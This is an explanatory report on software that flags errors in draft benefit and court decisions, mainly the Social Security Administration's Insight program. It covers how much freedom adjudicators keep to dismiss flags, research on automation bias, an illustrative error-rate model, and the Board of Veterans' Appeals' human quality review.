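# AI that flags errors in draft decisions: how much discretion to leave with the adjudicator

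## How draft decisions are checked, and what is left to the official

Agencies and courts that decide large numbers of individual cases, from disability benefits to motions in civil suits, have begun to use software that reads a written decision before they issue it and points to passages that may be wrong. The adjudicator is the one official or judge whom the law makes responsible for the outcome of a case. A draft decision has findings and reasons, but the parties have not yet received it. A flag is a notice, from a program or a person, that a particular passage or finding may be wrong. A false flag marks something that is correct, and a missed error is one that no flag marks.

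*Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*, an article in The Regulatory Review by the law professors Daniel Ho and David Marcus and the former appeals judge Gerald Ray, argues that when an agency makes errors on a large scale, individual appeals leave many of them undetected. Some agencies therefore also run quality reviews, in which they check their own decisions for legal and factual errors, but their staff may have time for only a small sample. Software that flags errors can read every draft. The article cites Insight, a program at the US Social Security Administration (SSA) that flags more than 30 types of possible error. Ray had been a senior manager in the office that built it.

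An agency that installs such a program must decide what the adjudicator may do with a flag. It could let the adjudicator dismiss the flag and leave the decision unchanged. It could instead require a written response, a second person's agreement, or a correction even if the adjudicator disagrees.

### From the file to the issued decision

Decisions on disability benefit claims in the United States can be checked at several stages. The Social Security Administration (SSA) makes an initial determination on the claimant's file. A claimant who disagrees usually has four levels of review, which the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) lists as reconsideration, a hearing before an administrative law judge, review by the agency's Appeals Council, and the federal courts.

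At the hearing, the judge is the adjudicator and works through five questions in order. Is the claimant still doing substantial paid work? Is there a severe impairment? Does it match an entry in the agency's list of disabling conditions? If not, could the claimant still do their past work? If not, could they do any other work? The last two questions depend on a finding called the residual functional capacity, which is the most a person can still do despite their impairments. A vocational expert may testify about jobs someone with that capacity could hold.

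A judge can have a staff decision writer draft the decision but must decide the case personally. The Social Security Administration's *Decision Writing Instructions* (2026) require the judge to give the writer the outcome, the findings at each step and the reasons for them. The judge remains solely responsible for every finding of fact and conclusion of law. The underlying regulation, which J. J. Keller's *The decision of an administrative law judge* (2026) reproduces, requires a written decision that gives findings and reasons and rests on the preponderance of the evidence. A program can first check for errors while the writer is drafting, for example by comparing the capacity findings in two paragraphs, or a stated age with a date of birth.

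The draft then goes to the judge, which provides the second opportunity to check it. The Social Security Administration's *Writing the Decision* (2017) requires the judge to proofread the draft and verify dates, Social Security numbers and citations. Quality review specialists also examine drafts at this stage. Courts can check drafts at the same point. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) reports that some civil judges in the county began using software that drafts tentative rulings early that year, and that the county promises an independent review of AI-assisted orders before publication.

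Signing ends the period in which a draft can be checked. Under the Social Security Administration's *Administrative Law Judge Electronic Signature of Fully Favorable and Partially Favorable Decisions* (2015), only the assigned judge, or the office's chief judge acting under that judge's delegated authority, may sign. The agency then mails the decision to the parties. El Cronista reports that in October 2026 the agency began replacing the long decision document with a short Decision Notice in a limited number of fully favorable cases, with the detail in a worksheet in the electronic case folder. A program that read only the notice would have little reasoning to check in those cases.

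The agency can review a decision on its own initiative after issuing it. The Social Security Administration's regulation *Appeals Council initiates review* gives the Council 60 days from the date of the decision to start a review, and has staff select cases before the agency carries out the decision. Staff may sample at random or select fact patterns that make error more likely, but may not select by the identity of the judge or the office. The Social Security Administration (2015) assigns this work to a Division of Quality Review, which can also study groups of cases after the agency has carried out the decisions. By the Inspector General's count, pre-payment review covered only 1.6 percent of favorable hearing decisions in fiscal years 2014 and 2015.

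The other route is the claimant's appeal. An appeal can correct a wrongful denial, but a claimant who won by mistake has no reason to file one. Appeals are also slow. If the Appeals Council finds an error, it may remand the case (send it back for the judge to decide again), and in January 2019 the average wait at the hearing level was 532 days. Correcting the error in the draft would have spared the claimant the remand.

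### Two senses of discretion

"Keeping discretion" over a flag can mean two things. One is keeping legal discretion, which is the choice between lawful outcomes that a statute gives the adjudicator. The other is being free to dismiss the flag and move on, which is a matter of office procedure.

An official's freedom to dismiss a flag is separate from the official's legal discretion over the decision. Disability insurance, for example, covers a claimant only up to a date that follows from the record, and a judge has no legal discretion over that date. If a program flags a wrong date in the draft, the agency may still let the judge dismiss the flag without explanation. Conversely, a licensing statute may let an official choose between a warning and a suspension. The agency could require a written answer to every flag on the official's reasoning, and the official would still have that choice.

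A rule that made the official adopt the program's preferred penalty, however, would be unlawful. Lawyers call this fettering, which means surrendering legal discretion to a fixed rule or to someone else's judgment. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the British public sector, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) think that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches the principle against fettering too, so an official who may dismiss flags but never does could be in breach.

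The Appeals Council's grounds for reviewing a judge's decision include an apparent abuse of discretion, an error of law, and findings without substantial evidence, which J. J. Keller's *Cases the Appeals Council will review* (2026) lists separately. An AI can therefore flag an error of law without second-guessing the adjudicator's discretion.

Much of a disability judge's work resembles neither the insured date example nor the penalty example. The judge must evaluate each medical opinion in the file and, for newer claims, discuss how well the doctor supported it and how consistent it is with the other evidence. Whether the draft discusses those two factors is a question of fact, but deciding whether to believe the opinion takes judgment, and two careful judges can read the same file and disagree. The judge therefore has much better grounds for resisting a flag on the conclusion than a flag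 on a missing discussion, though the two may look alike on the screen.

### Five arrangements, from most freedom to least

With a *voluntary tool*, the adjudicator or a staff member decides whether to run the program. SSA's appeals staff used Insight this way at the time of the 2019 audit. A voluntary tool leaves the most freedom, since a person can avoid flags by not running it, but the people who make the most errors may be the ones who don't run it.

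Under a *mandatory run with a free response*, the user must run the program but may dismiss any flag without giving a reason. This ensures that the flags reach the screen, but does not by itself ensure that anyone reads them carefully. SSA required decision writers to use Insight on fully favorable decisions.

Under *comply or explain*, the adjudicator must either change the draft or record reasons for not doing so. The Social Security Administration has a rule of this kind that needs no software. The residual functional capacity in the judge's instructions must match one that the judge put to the vocational expert at the hearing, or the judge must explain the discrepancy. If the expert testified about a person who can stand for six hours and the decision describes one who can stand for two, the testimony does not support the decision. Where there is a good reason for the mismatch, the judge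 can explain it and leave the instructions unchanged.

Written reasons for rejecting a flag give an agency a record from which it can learn how often its flags are false. But writing them takes time when the flag is wrong, and an overworked official may find it quicker to comply. In the evidence that Zerilli and colleagues gathered, accountability seems to make officials more discriminating about an algorithm's output, but designs that force users to pay attention tend to leave them dissatisfied.

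Requiring *a second person's approval* means the adjudicator can't dismiss a flag alone. Social Security already handles some disagreements between appeals staff in a similar way. Under the Social Security Administration's *Own-Motion Review on Appeals Council's Initiative* (2022), an appeals officer who disagrees with an analyst's recommendation and thinks the Appeals Council may need to step in refers the case to an administrative appeals judge. Agency policy also requires two appeals judges to sign the Council's own favorable, unfavorable and remand decisions. A second signature is more useful if the signer reads the case file, because errors that the program missed can't be found from the flag and the adjudicator's reply alone.

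Under *binding correction*, the adjudicator must change every flagged point, even when they disagree with the flag. The closest existing model is the remand. A judge who receives a case back from the Appeals Council or a federal court must follow all the directives in the order. But a remand comes from a body that has legal authority over the judge and has considered the particular case. A program has no such authority, so the argument for making its flags binding has to rest on accuracy. Zerilli and colleagues make a general version of this argument. They hold that where a machine performs substantially better than people at a task, human interference can make results worse, and the organization should bar it. They would leave work that calls for judgment or empathy to people, which includes a good part of what an adjudicator does.

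An agency can also use different arrangements for different kinds of flag. For instance, it could require the adjudicator to correct an arithmetical error but apply "comply or explain" to a gap in the reasoning, so that the adjudicator must either fix the gap or explain why they haven't.

### Automation bias

The freedom to dismiss a flag is useful only if adjudicators use it well. A long line of research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, gives reason to doubt that they will. An adjudicator may follow a wrong flag and spoil a sound passage, which psychologists call a commission error, or may take the absence of a flag as proof that nothing is wrong, which they call an omission error.

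The concept came out of aviation research. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research agreement with NASA, describes four years of work with Kathleen Mosier on what the group had begun to call automation bias. In one experiment, 80 undergraduates performed a simulated flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when their craft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six others.

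Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, although a glance at the instruments would have revealed the mistake. Only one person followed none, and 23 percent followed all six. Excessive trust in the aid does not easily explain these errors, because the students estimated its reliability at about 82 percent when it was actually 94 percent. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for the group without it. An imperfect aid can therefore improve overall performance while causing errors that people working alone would rarely make.

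A judge with a file works under very different conditions from undergraduates with ten seconds to respond to a gauge, but experience may not protect the judge much from automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covers both automation bias and complacency, a related slackening of attention that occurs when several tasks compete for it, as they do in a hearing office with a backlog. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and found that simple practice does not eliminate it. There is less direct evidence on officials. Zerilli and colleagues examined 35 reviews of AI in government and were surprised by how little they covered automation bias.

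### The error rate after checking

A short formula shows how these pieces combine. Let e be the share of drafts that contain an error, r the share of those that the program flags, and f the share of sound drafts that it flags by mistake. Let a be the chance that the adjudicator accepts a true flag and so corrects the error. Let b be the chance that the adjudicator accepts a false flag and so spoils a sound draft. The share of decisions that go out with an error is then

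e(1 − ra) + (1 − e)fb

The first term counts errors that survive, either because the program missed them or because the adjudicator dismissed a true flag. The second counts errors that the checking introduced. Under binding correction the adjudicator cannot dismiss a flag, so a and b both equal 1.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, 200 contain an error (e = 0.20). The program flags 140 of these (r = 0.70) and misses 60. It also flags 80 of the 800 sound drafts (f = 0.10). An adjudicator who is free to dismiss flags accepts 80 percent of the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones (a = 0.80, b = 0.20). The result is 104 bad decisions: 60 missed errors, 28 true flags wrongly dismissed and 16 sound drafts made wrong. Binding correction fixes the 28 but makes all 80 falsely flagged drafts wrong, for a total of 140 bad decisions. In this example, both approaches produce fewer bad decisions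 than the 200 expected without the program, and freedom to dismiss produces the fewest.

A more precise program reverses the order. The table keeps the other invented values and changes only f.

| Share of sound drafts flagged (f) | Errors with freedom to dismiss | Errors with binding correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 14.0% |
| 4.4% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 9.1% | 7.6% |

Binding correction produces fewer errors than letting the adjudicator decide when er(1 − a) is greater than (1 − e)f(1 − b). This happens when the true flags that the adjudicator would wrongly dismiss outnumber the false flags that the adjudicator would rightly dismiss. The better choice therefore depends on how well the adjudicator judges flags as well as on the quality of the program. In the first example, an adjudicator who accepted half of all flags regardless of merit (a = b = 0.50) would produce 17 percent errors,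 compared with 14 percent under binding correction.

The intermediate arrangements change these quantities. If staff ran a voluntary tool on a random half of the drafts, the error rate would be 15.2 percent instead of 10.4 percent. A duty to explain dismissals would probably raise both a and b, because dismissing a flag would take more work. With a at 0.90, the error rate would fall to 9.8 percent if b were 0.30 but rise to 12.2 percent if b were 0.60. These figures are also invented, and an office would have to measure its own a and b to find out which pair is closer.

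So far e has stayed fixed, but automation bias may change it. The bias affects b when people follow wrong flags, and it may also raise e, because writers and judges who expect the program to catch mistakes may leave more of them in the draft. If e rises from 0.20 to 0.25 in the first example, the error rate with freedom to dismiss flags rises from 10.4 to 12.5 percent, which removes about a fifth of the benefit. The office would be worse off than with no program only if e rose above about 0.43, more than twice its original level. With a weaker program, a smaller rise would be enough. Also, r covers errors of every kind, and a program that looks for internal contradictions will pass a draft that consistently misreads the medical evidence.

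The formula counts every error equally, although some are more serious than others. A misspelled name does little harm, while a wrong start date for a disability can change what the claimant receives. Errors also affect different people. A wrongful denial leaves a disabled person without income, and a wrongful grant costs the public fund money. The total can therefore improve while either claimants or the fund do worse. A check that covers only favorable drafts, as SSA's compulsory check did in 2019, cannot catch a wrongful denial.

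Some flags also can't be counted as right or wrong until someone decides whose reading is the standard. For example, two careful judges could reach different conclusions about a doctor's opinion. If an agency uses the program's reading as the standard, it will record every dismissed flag as a mistake, and requiring adjudicators to accept the program's corrections will then look perfect only because of how the agency defined a mistake.

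## Human reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, 2003 to 2016

For years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), had lawyers check a random sample of its judges' draft decisions for errors. The judges were free to correct a draft or leave it alone. The results give a baseline without AI, against which error-flagging software can be compared.

The Board hears appeals from veterans dissatisfied with VA's first decision on a claim, usually for disability compensation. Roughly 90 judges historically decided about 50,000 cases a year. A veteran who loses at the Board can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, an independent court that may affirm, reverse or remand the decision.

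### How the review worked

The Board set up its quality review program in 1998. According to *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), the Board picked 5 to 10 percent of draft opinions at random for a team of full-time staff attorneys to read. An attorney who found a legal error wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. If the attorney found no error, the judge received nothing. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) advises agencies to tell judges when a review finds no errors, because otherwise a judge can't tell whether a draft passed review or was never reviewed.

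The researchers had data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Because drafts were selected for review at random, the reviewed and unreviewed groups should have had about the same mix of judges, medical conditions and mistakes before any attorney opened a file. A later difference in how often the court sent their decisions back would then be an effect of the review. If the attorneys had instead chosen the drafts that looked weakest, the reviewed decisions might have done worse in court than the rest even if the review had improved every one of them.

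Just before the study period, the Board did not make sure to sample decisions from the end of the fiscal year, according to *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) reported that VA had since taken steps to correct its sampling. Such a gap would bias the comparison only if decisions from those weeks differed from the others.

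Comparing cases also can't detect learning. A judge who received a memorandum in March might write better decisions in April, but those later decisions would fall into both groups. The court's figures show little sign of such learning across the Board. In fiscal years 1999 and 2000, the court remanded or reversed, at least in part, about 67 percent of the Board decisions it decided on the merits. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda 2023), GAO testimony to Congress, put the share of appealed cases remanded in whole or part at over 80 percent for 2019 to 2022, though the two figures don't count quite the same cases.

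### The effect on appeals and remands

Ho and colleagues found that the review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands, and they describe their estimates as precise. Ho reported the same result at a symposium of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure. According to his remarks in the session transcript, *Managing Federal Agency Adjudication Programs* (2020), veterans appealed reviewed and unreviewed decisions at indistinguishable rates. The court was also equally likely to reverse or remand an appealed decision whether or not an attorney had reviewed the draft.

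The attorneys recorded few errors. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), the Board published an accuracy rate of 91 to 95 percent for over a decade. This rate is the share of reviewed drafts without a recorded error, so the attorneys must have recorded errors in roughly 5 to 9 percent of the drafts they read. It is harder to establish how often judges then changed the draft. In 2023, Curda found that the Board still did not monitor whether judges made changes.

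Because the attorneys flagged so few drafts, the review could have lowered the remand rate only slightly, even if judges had accepted every flag. Suppose the attorneys flag 6 of every 100 drafts and the judges correct all six. Suppose also that the court would have remanded any of the six on appeal, and that correction lowers their remand rate to 75 percent, which is about the rate for appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error. The review would then lower the remand rate among all appealed decisions from 76.5 to 75 percent.

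The study could easily miss a change that small. If the Board reviewed 5 percent of 600,000 drafts and veterans appealed a tenth of those decisions, about 3,000 reviewed decisions reached the court. In a group that size, chance alone could move the remand rate by about 1.5 points in either direction. If the corrections had made all six drafts safe from remand, the rate would have fallen by 6 points, which the study should have detected. These are round numbers for illustration, not the study's estimates, but they suggest that the null result is compatible with a program that fixed a few faults and left others in the same drafts, and not with one that regularly turned bad decisions into sound ones.

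### A 94 percent accuracy rate

The Board reported that 94 percent of its decisions were accurate in 2018, when its output rose from 52,661 cases to 85,288. Ho and Marcus criticize the accuracy figure in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an opinion article on the website of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. They write that the court reversed or remanded three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the review team had found free of error.

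Part of the gap comes from which cases reach the court, since dissatisfied veterans may appeal only if they expect to succeed or can find a lawyer. In fiscal years 1999 and 2000, veterans appealed an estimated 10 percent of the Board's decisions. If 10 of every 100 decisions go to the court and the court sends back 7 or 8, the Board could in principle have got the other 90 right, and its true accuracy would be around 92 percent, only slightly below the published rate.

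That is a generous assumption, because the attorneys themselves found errors in decisions that nobody appealed, at rates that Ho, speaking to ACUS, called "pretty high". Ho and Marcus also report that when the attorneys and the court examined the same decisions, the attorneys identified defective rationales at one-sixth the court's rate. Selection can't explain that difference.

The court's remand rate is also a flawed measure of error. It includes cases in which the court sent back only one of several issues, and appealed compensation cases averaged three contested issues around 2000. Many remands never come before a judge, because the veteran's representative and VA's lawyers agree in mediation that the case should go back and file a joint motion, which the clerk of the court grants. In its reply to Curda, the Board argued that these motions often do not reflect the quality of its decisions,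 and that the court reverses outright only one or two dozen of the 7,000 to 9,000 appeals filed each year.

Court officials were less reassuring, telling the auditors that a joint motion generally involves an acknowledgement that VA made a factual or legal error or needs more information before it can decide. About three-quarters of the remand reasons the Board recorded concerned "reasons or bases", meaning that the Board had not explained its findings adequately. A badly explained decision can still reach the right result, so the remand rate overstates how often veterans received the wrong outcome. But an inadequate explanation is a legal error that the attorneys could have flagged in the draft. GAO's list of the attorneys' review criteria in 2002 already included whether the judge had clearly explained the decision.

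### The conflict between measuring and correcting

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the program's failure was "likely by design". The review was supposed to correct errors, but it also supplied the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress under the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993. An attorney who recorded an error might help the veteran but would also lower that rate. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by the same four researchers, goes further and argues that the Board used the program to mollify Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

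The definition of an error became narrower, starting with a recommendation from GAO. In 2001 reviewers checked six areas, from whether the judge had addressed every issue to grammar and spelling, and a decision failed if it had a single deficiency in any area. The Board reported 87 percent accuracy that year, against a goal of 90 percent. Excluding formatting errors would have raised the figure to 92 percent. In 2002 GAO recommended that the Board count only deficiencies likely to make the court reverse or remand, since trivial errors could obscure serious ones, and VA agreed.

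That change should have brought the reviewers' standard closer to the court's, but Ho said at the symposium that the program's two purposes led it to become quite distinct from the one an appeals court would use. The comparison of the same decisions supports his account. If the reviewers had been trying to predict the court's objections, they should have found inadequate explanations far more often than they did. The Board also had warning of a problem in 2010, when, Stanford News reports, VA's own general counsel questioned the accuracy rate because so many cases were coming back from the court.

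The evidence for this explanation is still weaker than the evidence that the program had no effect. The Board chose drafts for review at random, but it never randomly assigned some attorneys to a team whose findings would stay out of the published rate, which would have directly tested whether the statistic made reviewers more lenient. The explanation depends on internal records and interviews, and one of the four researchers, David Ames, had been chief of the review office. He knew the process firsthand, but while running it he had also come to suspect that the work was not helping veterans. Reviewers might also have flagged only clear-cut errors out of respect for the judges' independence, rather than because of the statistic.

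### Judges, reviewers or the court

A simpler explanation is that judges dismissed the memoranda, but that can't explain why the court remanded so many decisions on which the attorneys had raised no flag. Judges did have reason to dismiss flags, since correcting a draft takes time and Ho and Marcus report that a judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week. One judge told them that he was signing decisions he would never have signed in earlier years.

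The reviewing attorneys flagged at most about one-sixth of the defective rationales (r in the earlier formula), measured against the court's findings. Even if the Board had made every correction binding, at least about five-sixths of those defects would have stayed in the decisions. Giving the judges less discretion would therefore have done little for accuracy unless the attorneys also flagged more errors.

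The attorneys may have missed these defects because they lacked time or information, not because of pressure from the accuracy rate. A typical case has thousands of pages of exhibits, and a reader may not notice that an explanation is inadequate without knowing what evidence the judge left out. In the Board's later review process, its reviewers and the court were still finding different problems. From fiscal year 2020 to 2022, 31 percent of the errors that reviewers recorded in cases under the current appeals law were unnecessary remands to VA's benefits office. Failures to address an issue made up another 14 percent, and failures to address a theory or contention made up 12 percent. Inadequate explanation, the court's most frequent complaint, was not among the errors that reviewers recorded most often.

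Board officials place more of the blame on the court. They told the auditors that the statute does not define "reasons or bases" and that this vagueness gives the court broad license to remand. The Board also cited research finding that the court's judges reach inconsistent results when they decide cases alone. If so, nobody could have reliably predicted which drafts would come back. But a reviewer who predicted that every appealed decision would come back would have been right about three times out of four. Inconsistent rulings might explain why reviewers flagged the wrong drafts, but not why they passed more than nine out of ten.

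The evidence therefore points most strongly to missed errors. The reason the attorneys missed them is less certain. Pressure from the accuracy rate, the size of the files and deference to the judges could all have contributed.

### The Board's later process

GAO returned to the Board in 2022 and 2023 and found much the same arrangement under a renamed office. As Curda describes it, attorneys used checklists to review about 300 randomly selected drafts a month for errors that the Board called "undebatable". A majority of the attorneys and the head of the office had to agree before a memorandum went to the judge. A judge who disagreed could ask for reconsideration, which happened about once a month, and the Board's chief counsel then decided whether the error stood. Even if it did, the judge could leave the draft unchanged.

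The Board justified the high threshold by the need to respect judicial discretion. But a judge who may dismiss a flag loses very little when a reviewer raises a debatable point. The threshold would make more sense if the flags were binding. Because they were optional, the Board could have set a lower threshold and received many useful flags that the strict one excluded.

In fiscal year 2022 the reviewers found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled under the current appeals law, an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent. The auditors estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's decisions under this law may have contained errors, though judges may have corrected some before the Board issued them. They found that one official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked the work, and that the Board had lost the original data for two of the four years they examined. Board officials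 said they were unsure whether tracking the judges' corrections would be useful, since the judges had the final say over benefits.

The Board has since started to track them. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a web page where the auditors follow up on their recommendations, describes a written procedure that the Board adopted in December 2024. A second official must now certify the calculation, and the Board has renamed the "accuracy rate" the "quality assurance rate". Each error memorandum now has a section where the judge must state within 10 days whether they will correct the error. This goes further than a free response, but it is not comply or explain unless the judge must also give reasons for refusing.

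The Board calculates a compliance rate from these answers, and officials described the rate as high as of July 2025. It counts judges who say they have made or will make the correction, so it does not confirm that the issued decision changed. Reviewers who flag only undebatable errors would also be expected to produce a high rate, and they could raise it further by not sending memoranda that judges might reject. The old conflict could return this way, and an agency that judged Insight by how often staff accepted its flags would have the same problem.

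As of March 2025 the Board had hired a consultant to help it study the causes of common errors and remands. It had also begun sending judges monthly reports on their own decisions that the court had remanded, so that they got feedback based on the court's standard as well as the reviewers'. GAO was still waiting for a written plan and for evidence that the Board was assessing the results. The Board continued to reject another recommendation, to study how consistently its judges decide cases, arguing that forcing consistency would interfere with their independence. GAO replied that the study was meant to find misunderstandings of the law and help judges correct them, and would not require any judge to change a decision.

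## Error-flagging software in American benefits: Social Security's Insight and a food-assistance simulation

The attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals could read only a sample of drafts, and they flagged few of the defects that the court later found. Insight, the Social Security Administration's program, can run on any draft in a format it supports, and it applies the same checks each time. Kurt Glaze, an agency attorney interested in computer science, proposed it in 2015 to the appeals office, whose analysts, appeals officers and judges review hearing decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how Insight works. The paper is partly an insider account, since Glaze, who was in charge of the program, wrote it with Ray and others.

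### How Insight checks a draft

When a staff member opens the draft and clicks a button, Insight extracts the findings and reasons from the text using natural language processing, a set of techniques for turning prose into data. It also fetches facts from the agency's case systems, such as the claimant's date of birth and earlier claims. It then checks for about 30 kinds of quality issue by comparing the text with those facts or one part of the text with another. It finds some issues with fixed rules that people wrote, and others with a statistical classifier, which estimates from past examples how likely a passage is to contain a particular fault. Staff who knew disability law had to label those examples by hand.

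One of the checks tests whether an age-related regulation cited in the draft applies to the claimant. At the last step of the disability test, the agency often relies on tables, known as the Grid Rules, that direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" based on the claimant's remaining capacity, age, education and work history. Claimants enter the "advanced age" category at 55, when the rules become more lenient.

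Suppose a draft grants benefits from March 1, 2026 and cites a rule for claimants of advanced age. Insight reads the rule and the start date from the draft and takes the date of birth, May 20, 1971, from the case system. The claimant was 54 on the start date, so the program flags the draft.

The flag shows an inconsistency but not its cause. The writer may have cited the wrong rule, the disability may have begun in May, after the claimant's birthday, or the case system may have the wrong date of birth. The decision may also be correct, because Social Security's regulations let an adjudicator consider the higher age category for someone within a few months of reaching it. A check that compared only the dates would flag a judge who had used that discretion properly.

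### Why the format of the decision matters

The five-step disability test makes this kind of extraction much easier. It fixes which findings a decision must contain and in what order, and the agency's templates have a prompt for each step in that order. A program that finds the step two heading can treat the next sentences as concerning the severity of the claimant's impairments. The format is regular enough that a claimant's representative can use it to submit a proposed favorable decision. According to MassLegalServices' *New Findings intergrated Templates (FIT) for Adult Fully Favorable decisions*, staff can convert the proposal into the judge's decision if the judge agrees and the representative has filled in the template correctly.

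Decisions outside the standard format are harder to check. The SSA Office of the Inspector General listed several kinds that the hearing offices left out of their plans for Insight in 2019, including paper cases, dismissals, partially favorable decisions, decisions written without the templates, and cases that depend on whether drug or alcohol addiction contributes to the disability. Some of these are among the more complicated decisions a judge writes, so the agency couldn't learn much about them from a high score on the standard cases.

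The appeals office had also spent years working on its own rules before anyone wrote the software. Its members mapped about 2,000 types of decision onto a decision tree, recorded why cases came back from the courts, and rewrote guidance that staff kept misreading. Glaze and colleagues report that the office found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had adopted shortcuts that skipped part of the required analysis but usually led to an acceptable result. If that is right, it supports letting adjudicators dismiss flags, because someone who skipped a step by accident has little reason to defend the omission. But the finding comes from the office's own reviews, which looked for departures from policy and would be less likely to catch a judge who followed every step but weighed the evidence badly.

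Fixed rules also need updating when policy changes. *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that on October 28, 2026 the agency reorganized its instruction on claimants who can do less than the full range of sedentary work. Adjudicators must consider whether a claimant's limitations "slightly or significantly" reduce the range of jobs open to them. A program can check that the draft addresses this question, but choosing between "slightly" and "significantly" takes judgment. Larger policy changes could make whole groups of flags wrong at once. The Empire Justice Center, a New York legal services organization, reported in January 2026 that the agency had backed away from a sweeping proposal to rewrite its vocational rules, on which the age check depends.

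### Evidence that the draft leaves out

Insight reads little beyond the draft, so if an internally consistent draft leaves out a doctor's letter that contradicts its findings, Insight can't detect the omission. A human reviewer who opened the file might notice it. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that such tools need the same information as people to match people's accuracy and breadth. One user told the auditors that he had found several legal errors in a decision that Insight had not flagged.

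The agency has been building systems that could narrow this gap. The Social Security Administration's AI inventory (2024) lists IMAGEN, a tool that turns medical records into searchable data for the staff who decide claims. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes federal support for improving it. In *Social Security Announces AI Enhancements for Hearings Recordings* (2025), the Social Security Administration said that software for transcribing hearings with generative AI would reach every hearing office that month.

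A program with access to the medical records and the hearing transcript could check whether the draft addresses a major diagnosis in the records, or whether its account of the claimant's capacity matches what the judge told the vocational expert. Mistakes in either source would also affect its checks. If the transcript recorded "six hours" where the judge had said "two", the program would flag a correct draft.

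### Who answers the flag

Insight does not decide any part of a case or recommend a remedy. Staff are trained, and reminded on screen, to treat a flag as the start of their own analysis. In the age example, the user would have to work out whether to change the rule, the date or neither.

The person who reviews Insight's flags is often not the adjudicator. In the appeals office, an analyst may run Insight on a decision that a hearing judge has already issued before recommending an outcome to an appeals officer or appeals judge. In the hearing offices, decision writers run the program. Writers can correct a mistyped date on their own, but they have no authority to replace the judge's finding about what the claimant can still do. If a flag concerns that finding, the writer can choose whether to raise it with the judge.

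Leaving people free to dismiss flags can therefore give that choice to the writer instead of the judge. If the writer dismisses a true flag, the judge may sign the decision without knowing that the program had questioned it. In the auditors' survey, eight respondents from the hearing offices suggested that judges use Insight themselves, but judges may not have much time for it. Ortis reports in *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* that the number of cases judges completed per day had risen by nearly 20 percent over the previous year.

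Flags can prevent an error only at the drafting stage, when they also create the most work for the user. One user said that Insight gave most of its feedback after the writer had finished the draft, so acting on it meant rewriting part of the decision. Among hearing-office users, 16 said the program slowed them down and 7 said it made them faster. In the appeals office, where analysts were reviewing other people's decisions, 75 said it made them faster and 15 said it slowed them down.

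Staff may also feel less free to dismiss a flag if they expect someone to count their dismissals. The Social Security Administration's entry in the federal data catalogue, *INSIGHT*, describes the program as a source of structured data on the content and quality of hearing decisions, for use in workload analysis and other predictive models. Glaze and colleagues suggest that agencies collecting data on how staff work could promise not to use it in performance evaluations. Such a promise would matter even more for judges, whom the law protects from some kinds of agency pressure.

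### Checking grants before denials

The agency made Insight compulsory for fully favorable decisions first. It had just shortened the template for these decisions to focus writers on the key points, which probably made the decisions easier to check. Starting there also made financial sense, because a successful claimant receives about $270,000 in benefits over a lifetime, plus Medicare coverage.

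But this order uses the extra check to protect the public fund before it protects claimants. A flag on a grant may lead to a better explanation, a later start date or a denial. Only the better explanation can help the claimant, because it makes the grant more likely to survive if the agency reviews the case. A claimant whose denial contains an error still has to appeal, and Glaze and colleagues cite a GAO finding that nearly 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on their appeals.

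Starting with grants also fits badly with the agency's stated goal of reducing remands. Winning claimants rarely appeal, and the Appeals Council selected very few grants for its own review, so even eliminating every error in grants would hardly have changed the total number of remands. The hearing offices did plan to extend the requirement to unfavorable decisions, after a review of whether the flags matched agency policy. The agency also has other ways of checking denials. Its 2024 inventory lists machine-learning models that select the disability determinations most likely to be wrong, including denials, for human review.

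### What the 2019 audit found

The appeals office tested Insight in early 2017 with 46 volunteer analysts, who used it on 660 decisions. That August, the agency offered the program to all appeals staff. The office then studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months. During that period, analysts ran Insight 55 to 60 percent of the time, and the appeals officers and judges above them ran it about 25 percent of the time.

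| Measure | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases sent back to the analyst for more work | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Analysts who used Insight also finished cases 4.7 days sooner on average, after the office excluded some delays unrelated to the program.

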